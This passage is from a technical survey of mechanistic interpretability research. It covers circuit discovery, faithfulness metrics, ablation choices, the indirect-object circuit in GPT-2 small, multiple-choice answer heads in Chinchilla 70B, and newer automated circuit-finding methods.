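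Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but left out how the neurons work together. Their explanation is easiest to picture with four objects at the corners of a tetrahedron, where every permutation of the objects is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. A neuron's input weights record where each permutation takes one particular corner, measured along a fixed direction. The rotations and reflections are matrices, as in the representation account. But many permutations take that corner to the same place. These permutations form a coset, and the neuron's input is the same for all of them. For five objects, the figure has five corners and needs four dimensions.

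Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations for five objects much more often than the other. The unified account by Wu and colleagues also explains this difference. In their account, a circuit needs a neuron for every pair of corners. The common representation needs only five corners, and hence 25 neurons, whereas the rarer one needs at least ten corners and 100 neurons.

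Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks trained on the five-object group.

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average over networks with very different results. The unified account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed do not fit the account, some because they lack neurons for certain pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all of them have the properties that the two earlier papers described. The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence, since a better proof based on that account might have guaranteed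 more.

They also repeated the interventions that had supported the coset account, this time on a network where they knew that account could not hold. The effects were in the same direction as before. So successful interventions may rule out some explanations without giving much support to the one being tested.

This case is less troubling than XOR. The explanations based on representations and cosets described different aspects of one structure, and more detailed work on the weights showed how they fit together. Two accounts of a network can both be true when they describe different properties or levels of detail, but researchers may need years to find out whether accounts that seem to conflict are compatible in this way.

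### The cost of finding a circuit

Checking every possible circuit is feasible only in tiny networks. Four neurons have 15 non-empty combinations, while the 512 MLP neurons in the modular addition network have about 10¹⁵⁴. Researchers need shortcuts for larger networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied which questions about circuits can be answered efficiently. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a unit. Transformers contain MLP layers, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

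Many natural questions are NP-hard. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The table lists some of the results for explaining a network's behaviour on a single input.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output on its own? | NP-complete |
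| Is there a set of at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete |
| How many circuits of limited size give the same output? | #P-complete (at least as hard as the two above) |
| Which circuit gives the same output and contains at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Efficiently solvable |
| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another? | Efficiently solvable |

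Finding a small circuit that matches the network on *every* input is even harder, in a class that most computer scientists believe lies beyond NP. The problem is still hard if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

The fourth question is tractable because a researcher can answer it by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion works, and it needs the neuron deleted last. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron, but the circuit may still contain many useless neurons, and a different order of deletion may lead to a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods are actually solving this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find are often useful but not minimal, and why those circuits vary with the settings.

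These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can answer an NP-hard question for every network, but one may work on the networks people actually train. Software for logical satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, solves many large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate several of the single-input questions into that form. Trained networks might also have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods so often return unfaithful circuits. However, the methods might return unfaithful circuits because they are poor, not because the problem is hard.

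The hardness results also concern blind search through subsets of neurons, which is not how Nanda and colleagues found the modular addition algorithm. Barring an unexpected mathematical result, the hardness results do rule out a general-purpose tool that quickly finds the smallest faithful circuit in any network. A tool could still achieve something more modest, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is one attempt at automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

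### Mappings that can fit anything

Researchers who start from an algorithm rarely expect its variables to be stored in separate neurons. So they first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, using a reversible function called the alignment map. They swap some of those coordinates between runs, then convert back and let the network continue. The map is usually linear and does little more than rotate the axes, because researchers assume that features correspond to directions. But features could be stored in more complicated ways, so it seems natural to allow more flexible maps.

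Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, which makes the test meaningless. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every layer could still lead to any output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions roughly hold in practice. If each input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can use them to identify the input and steer the network to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

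Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Each test sentence mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one hidden variable, which records the order of the names. They tested it on openly available Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

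One reply is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A linear test can therefore fail, so passing it is informative. But the researcher has to assume how the network stores information before testing what it computes. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear maps on this evidence but could not formally justify the choice, and this is the dilemma their title refers to.

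A second reply is to test the map on new data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to other data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The perfect scores had depended on testing the map with names used to train it. Testing on new names is easy, and researchers can do it without first settling how networks represent things.

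### Untrained networks as a control

Random networks can mislead simpler methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This false result came from running many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which probes, circuit searches and feature searches produced plausible explanations of random networks.

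Its proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained one does better. One experiment trained a probe on each layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes on every layer comfortably beat random guessing, but none of their results differed significantly from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better, but only those on the middle layers beat the random copies.

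A random network can pass such tests because it scrambles its input but keeps some of the information in it. The words of a review are good clues to whether it is positive, and a probe can still detect some of those clues after several random layers. The BERT result therefore shows that the probe's score was no evidence that the model had computed anything, though the trained model may still use sentiment.

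The same control can also support a claim. Another experiment trained probes on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced that to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained model and the random copies was far larger than chance would produce. The trained model had added some geographical structure, though much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

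## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Researchers trained each of the small networks above on one chosen task. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It learned to predict web text, and its skills are by-products of that training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain one of these skills from input to output in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda counted the result as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Researchers now try out new methods on this circuit more often than on any other.

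The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. It is enough to list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences, though this figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model in its own run.

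### The sentence, head by head

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals a repeated name and its position |
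| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

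At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information less directly. A previous-token head has already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that record and attend to "went". The circuit uses this mechanism to locate the first "John". Elsewhere, it lets a model continue a repeated sequence, by predicting "went" after "John" because "went" followed "John" last time.

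The remaining steps happen at "to", where the model must predict the next word. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there into the residual stream at "to". Name-mover heads build their queries from that stream, so they attend less to "John". On average, they give 59% of their attention to the correct name, which they copy to the output. Negative name-mover heads attend to the same name but reduce its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the prediction, which would lower the loss during training when the model is wrong.

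The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", its position, or both. To find out, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the name had changed, the order had changed, or both had. A simple formula predicted the result with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal *t* is 1 for the subject's name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, and the heads' output mostly marks the place of the name to avoid. The position also seems to be relative, since adding words to the start of the sentence left the logit difference at 3.57.

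### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching could not have mapped these connections, because changing one head also changes every later head that depends on it. Wang and colleagues wanted the effect of one head (the sender) on one other part of the model (the receiver). Their method, path patching, needs a second prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This prompt has no single right answer. The procedure is:

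1. Run the model on both prompts and record what every head outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with that input at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute as usual.
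5. Compare the logit difference with its normal value.

The outputs of other heads cannot change in step 2, so the sender can affect the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. The researchers averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced the circuit backwards from the output. Patching the path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the name movers) to the final residual stream at "to" sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching the path from 10.7 or 11.10 (the negative name movers) raised it. Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into those heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

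Path patching shows that a connection matters but not what it does, so each class of heads needed its own checks. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. There is less evidence for some other classes. The researchers acknowledged skipping several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

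### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit by itself, the researchers used mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on three-name sentences from the same template. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, giving it a faithfulness score of 87%.

A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also tested a circuit with only 13 of the heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit they published. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit was the better one.

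When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name-mover heads, which normally contribute little, took over. The 13-head circuit has no such backups, so it fails when its name movers are removed. They therefore added a completeness test, in which they remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still perform alike.

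The 26-head circuit closely matched the full model when the researchers removed the same heads from both, either at random or a whole class at a time. They then searched for the most damaging combinations, adding one head at a time. For one of these, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the effect they were trying to explain. This showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the researchers could not tell what was missing because the worst combinations mixed heads from several classes in ways they could not interpret.

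The third test, minimality, is whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. All 26 had some effect, though in a few cases it was only about 1% of the original logit difference. The test counts effects in either direction. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed from the circuit, removing the third name mover raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although removing a name mover would be expected to lower it. Which heads belong in the circuit is also partly a matter of judgement. The researchers admitted that their cut-off for backup heads was arbitrary, and an earlier abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gave the total as 28.

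### The range of the explanation

All the test sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. The templates differ little. Two people appear together, and then one gives or says something to the other. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names in sentences like these.

The circuit does not explain why the model outputs a name at all, because mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across a template, including the information that a name should come next. The circuit also relies on the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each transformer layer. The researchers left these running throughout. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first changed the logit difference to −1.1, so "John" scored higher than "Mary". The paper's figure of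 1.1% for the circuit's share of the model counts only pairs of heads and token positions, so it excludes the MLP layers.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces the two people and the one about the gift. The model then scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the increase.

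This is a success, although the researchers conceded that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing about the circuit. It also shows that the explanation is incomplete. The procedure that the circuit is thought to implement would eliminate both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still ranked "Mary" higher more than three-quarters of the time, so something outside the explanation must determine the output in those cases. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the researchers found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to either name. Later work searched for circuits in models with billions of parameters.

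### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. They tested this 7-billion-parameter model, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

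For each attention layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more when an earlier one was missing. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

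Suppose a layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit. If the rest of the model compensates for 70% of the drop when the layer is removed, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the layer looks less than a third as important as it is. So a small effect from ablation does not show that a component is unimportant. It is also unclear whether the compensating parts belong in the circuit, since a circuit that includes them describes what the model can do when damaged and not just what it does on an ordinary run.

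McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers rather than single heads, so they did not identify individual backup heads like those in GPT-2. They don't know why models learn to compensate for losing a layer, since that never happens in normal use. One conjecture is that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that still work without it.

### How the ablation changes the score

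The 87% depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then re-scored the published circuit while varying a few reasonable choices:

- **What to ablate.** Cutting individual connections between components gave much higher scores than replacing the whole output of each head outside the circuit.
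- **What to put in its place.** Activations from one three-name sentence gave lower scores than an average over many.
- **Where to ablate.** Scores fell when the circuit's heads were kept at every word rather than only at the words where the circuit uses them.

Depending on the combination, the score could fall below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name, or rise above 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100%.

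The order of averaging and taking percentages also affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data too. Averaging first also hides how much the circuit's performance varies from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did consistently better when the subject came first ("When John and Mary") than when it came second, as in the example here.

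Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the mechanism that produces this information. Mean ablation preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues concluded that a task is not fully defined until researchers specify the ablation.

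A percentage also doesn't indicate what score would be good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with statistical tests of three properties that an ideal circuit should have. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The performance of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to that of the full model. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a randomly added one.

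| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves nothing relevant behind | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

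These tests are severe, and a circuit that fails them can still have value. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so its components clearly matter more for this task than randomly chosen ones. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while those from smaller transformers passed at least one.

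### Automated search

Finding the circuit by hand took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it temporarily replaces the value of each incoming connection with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit, but people still have to work out what its parts do.

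ACDC did well on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On indirect objects, one illustrated run recovered only heads from the published circuit. But ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, which hurt performance, because it searches for components that help. The results also varied with the threshold, the measure of performance and the choice of corrupted prompt.

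Agreement with a published circuit is a questionable measure of success when that circuit is known to be incomplete. Conmy and colleagues therefore also tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits should be beyond dispute. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from other prompts.

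Miller and colleagues later found the reason. In one compiled model, a disputed connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero erases the position information. When they defined the correct circuit using the same type of ablation as the search, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered it perfectly. So which connections count as part of the circuit depends on the type of ablation, even when people wrote the program themselves.

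AI agents are another way to automate the work, but this circuit is a poor test for them. It is widely described online, so an agent that appears to rediscover it may be remembering it from training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads and identifies some heads by number, though it credits the work to Anthropic.

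*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared standard for comparing methods across four tasks and five models. The best methods for locating circuits either estimated each component's importance with a mathematical approximation or learned which components to keep by optimisation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition based on the benchmark and reports gains from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. The competition scored entries by their faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, so the quality of its rankings depends on the quality of that measure.

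Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can at least identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including indirect object identification, and ten in partly artificial models with known mechanisms. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods found in the pretrained models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the full model less often on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

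Most of these errors were small. Choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points on average. The check on new prompts is not neutral either, because it also involves ablating the rest of the model. Other ablations gave worse results, however. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions of itself, mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues had used, ranked 33.9% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 4.4% for ablation with activations from other prompts.

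Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the unnatural inputs a circuit receives when the rest of the model is removed. Restoring some of the real signals from outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 wrongly ranked pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they made up to 50 attempts per pair, some of which restored 80% of the outside signals. Restoring about 5% was enough for 60 of the pairs, which is stronger evidence.

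In this study, the hand-made circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of new prompts, while circuits of the same size from the four automated methods averaged between 86% and 98%. A circuit can thus give nearly the same answers as the model, even though Miller and colleagues found that the strength of its preference on individual prompts is often quite different from the model's.

Researchers also compare circuits to find out whether two models work the same way, and the result can also depend on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, then listed the ten most important attention heads in each. The overlap was 0.666 on a scale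 from 0 to 1, roughly the score for two lists of ten that share eight entries. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, which showed that almost all of the apparent similarity came from how the heads were numbered.

The extracted components could still matter to the behaviour. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the parts that appeared in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for the corresponding single rules. Accuracy on the five types of multi-rule proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%.

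## Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied the methods that had worked on small models to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2022. Chinchilla has 80 MLP layers and 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Most circuit studies still use models the size of GPT-2 small or smaller, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

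The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. The team used six subjects in which Chinchilla did well. Each prompt lists four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to identify the right answer and then match it to its letter. Smaller Chinchilla models fail at the second step, as shown by scores near the 25% expected from guessing.

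| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model can answer some of the questions but cannot match its answers to their letters. It did no better than chance even on artificial questions where the task was to pick the option that matched a given word fragment. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the step from answer to letter.

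### From 5,200 components to 45

Because the residual stream is a sum, the team could calculate how much each head and MLP layer directly added to the logits of the four letters. They subtracted the average over the letters, so a component that raised all four logits equally scored zero. Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

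To test this set, the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question while replacing the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from a second question. This recovered most of the model's normal performance on the second question. So the 45 components carry the answer near the end of the computation, but the model may work it out elsewhere, because any set of components that the answer has to pass through would do well on this test.

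When the team patched the components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects than expected, and almost all 45 had a negative effect when the right answer was B. They could not explain either result, but suspected that other components were compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

They sorted the heads roughly into four types by where they attend from the final position:

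- **Correct-letter heads** attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit.
- **Single-letter heads** mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen a signal that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLP layers also favoured one or two particular letters. Chinchilla's score therefore comes partly from components that could not choose the right letter by themselves. The researchers focused on the correct-letter heads, which were able to choose it.

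### What the correct-letter heads compute

A correct-letter head compares its query at the final position with its key at each of the four letters. The queries and keys are vectors with 128 entries. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys, then kept only the three directions along which the results varied most. These directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance, yet patching in the compressed queries and keys worked as well as patching in the full ones.

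In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points roughly towards the corner for the right answer. In an idealised version, the keys are:

- A = (1, 1, 1)
- B = (1, −1, −1)
- C = (−1, 1, −1)
- D = (−1, −1, 1)

If the right answer is C and the query equals C's key, the query's dot product is 3 with that key and −1 with each of the others. Softmax then gives C about 95% of the attention. In every one of the real heads, though, at least two letters overlap considerably.

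Four points measured from their average always fit into three dimensions, so the number three alone is unsurprising. The more informative result is that a letter's key hardly changes from one question to the next. If the keys changed much, three dimensions would not be enough.

The researchers guessed that the three dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item". They tested this by changing the prompts.

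| Change to the prompt | Result with compressed queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence | Works about as well as before |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Almost no contribution from these heads, and Chinchilla itself does badly |

With other labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker, especially for numbers. The heads therefore seem to use both a general signal for list position and something specific to the letters A to D.

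Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the head as a short program that looks up each label's item number, finds the one that matches the right answer, and copies that label to the output. They acknowledged that names such as "item number" were only approximately right. Although this was the part of the circuit they understood best, the program left out information that matters on unusual inputs. For example, a reader could not tell from it what the head would do with the labels 1, 2, C and D. The researchers concluded that a detailed analysis would probably have to keep the original linear algebra.

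### How the model knows the right answer

Path patching traced the correct-letter heads' queries back to a few "content gatherer" heads, the most important being head 18 of layer 24. These attend from the final position to the end of the right answer's text. This requires some way of identifying the right answer, which the team did not find, so the circuit explains only how Chinchilla gets from the chosen answer to its letter. The team suggested that the content gatherers' queries might contain a compressed version of the question, which would match the most similar answer, but called this speculation.

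The study also covered only one benchmark and one closed model, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested two open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes on about 2,400 school science questions to identify the right answer from activations at several points after the last option. Then they shuffled the letters but kept the answers in the same order. Probes at the line break after the last option still tracked the right answer's position in the list, while probes at the end of the prompt tracked its new letter. So these models seem to choose an answer before they find its letter.

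The early signal may not control the output directly. When Wong and colleagues patched it from one run into another, the patch had almost no effect at the line break and a large effect only at the final token. Their work separates choosing an answer from choosing a letter more clearly than the Chinchilla study did, but it doesn't explain how the models choose the answer.

### Model size and type of attention

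Since Lieberum and colleagues analysed only one large model, they couldn't tell how much its size contributed to the difficulties. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared two families of models with different types of attention. Each head in the Pythia models has its own queries, keys and values, while the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Most large models in use today have grouped-query attention or something similar.

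Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut the model's performance by 80% on three tasks: indirect object identification, repeating a sequence (induction), and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 (cannot do the task) | 135 |
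| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The number depends much more on model family than on size, and Venkatesh concluded that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to analyse than people assume.

The comparison is less favourable to Qwen than it looks. Each removal in Qwen takes out a shared set of keys and values, which disables all six or seven heads that use it. If we count heads instead of removals, Qwen needs more than Pythia on indirect objects, and the difference on induction could disappear. Only the difference on facts is clearly too large to explain this way.

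A single point of failure is also not necessarily a circuit for the task. In both of the larger Qwen models, the same group of heads in the first layer was the most important for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts. These heads may do basic processing that many tasks need, in which case removing them would break the model without revealing how it recalls a fact. Venkatesh's control, which removed a random head from a middle layer, does not rule this out.

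The counts also depend on the test set. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on the full set of facts it knew. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals on facts, but its table gives one. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data and tokenizers, so isolating the effect of attention would require training matched models with and without grouping.

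Some evidence suggests that circuits in larger models need more components and preserve less of the model's behaviour. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The GPT-2 Large circuit had 312 components and preserved 86% of the behaviour, while the Llama-7B circuit had 487 and preserved 81%. A second task, choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, showed the same trend. However, Llama-7B is about nine times larger than GPT-2 Large, so the circuits grew far more slowly than the models. The two models also come from different families, so the trend may not be due to size alone.

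### Finding the parts faster

Computers now do much of the work of finding which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced interventions with a statistical method called CircuitLasso. It records activations while the model runs normally, then tries to predict each component's activation *x*ⱼ from the activations *x*ᵢ of earlier components. It chooses the weights *a*ᵢⱼ that minimise

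Σ (*x*ⱼ − Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |*a*ᵢⱼ|

where the first sum runs over the prompts. The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so most weights become exactly zero, and the remaining ones are the proposed connections.

On 17 small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for a leading method that approximates the effects of patching. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per circuit, while the other method took 49. Its weights describe statistical associations, which may not be causal. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which Yin and colleagues attribute to the two appearing together in the data.

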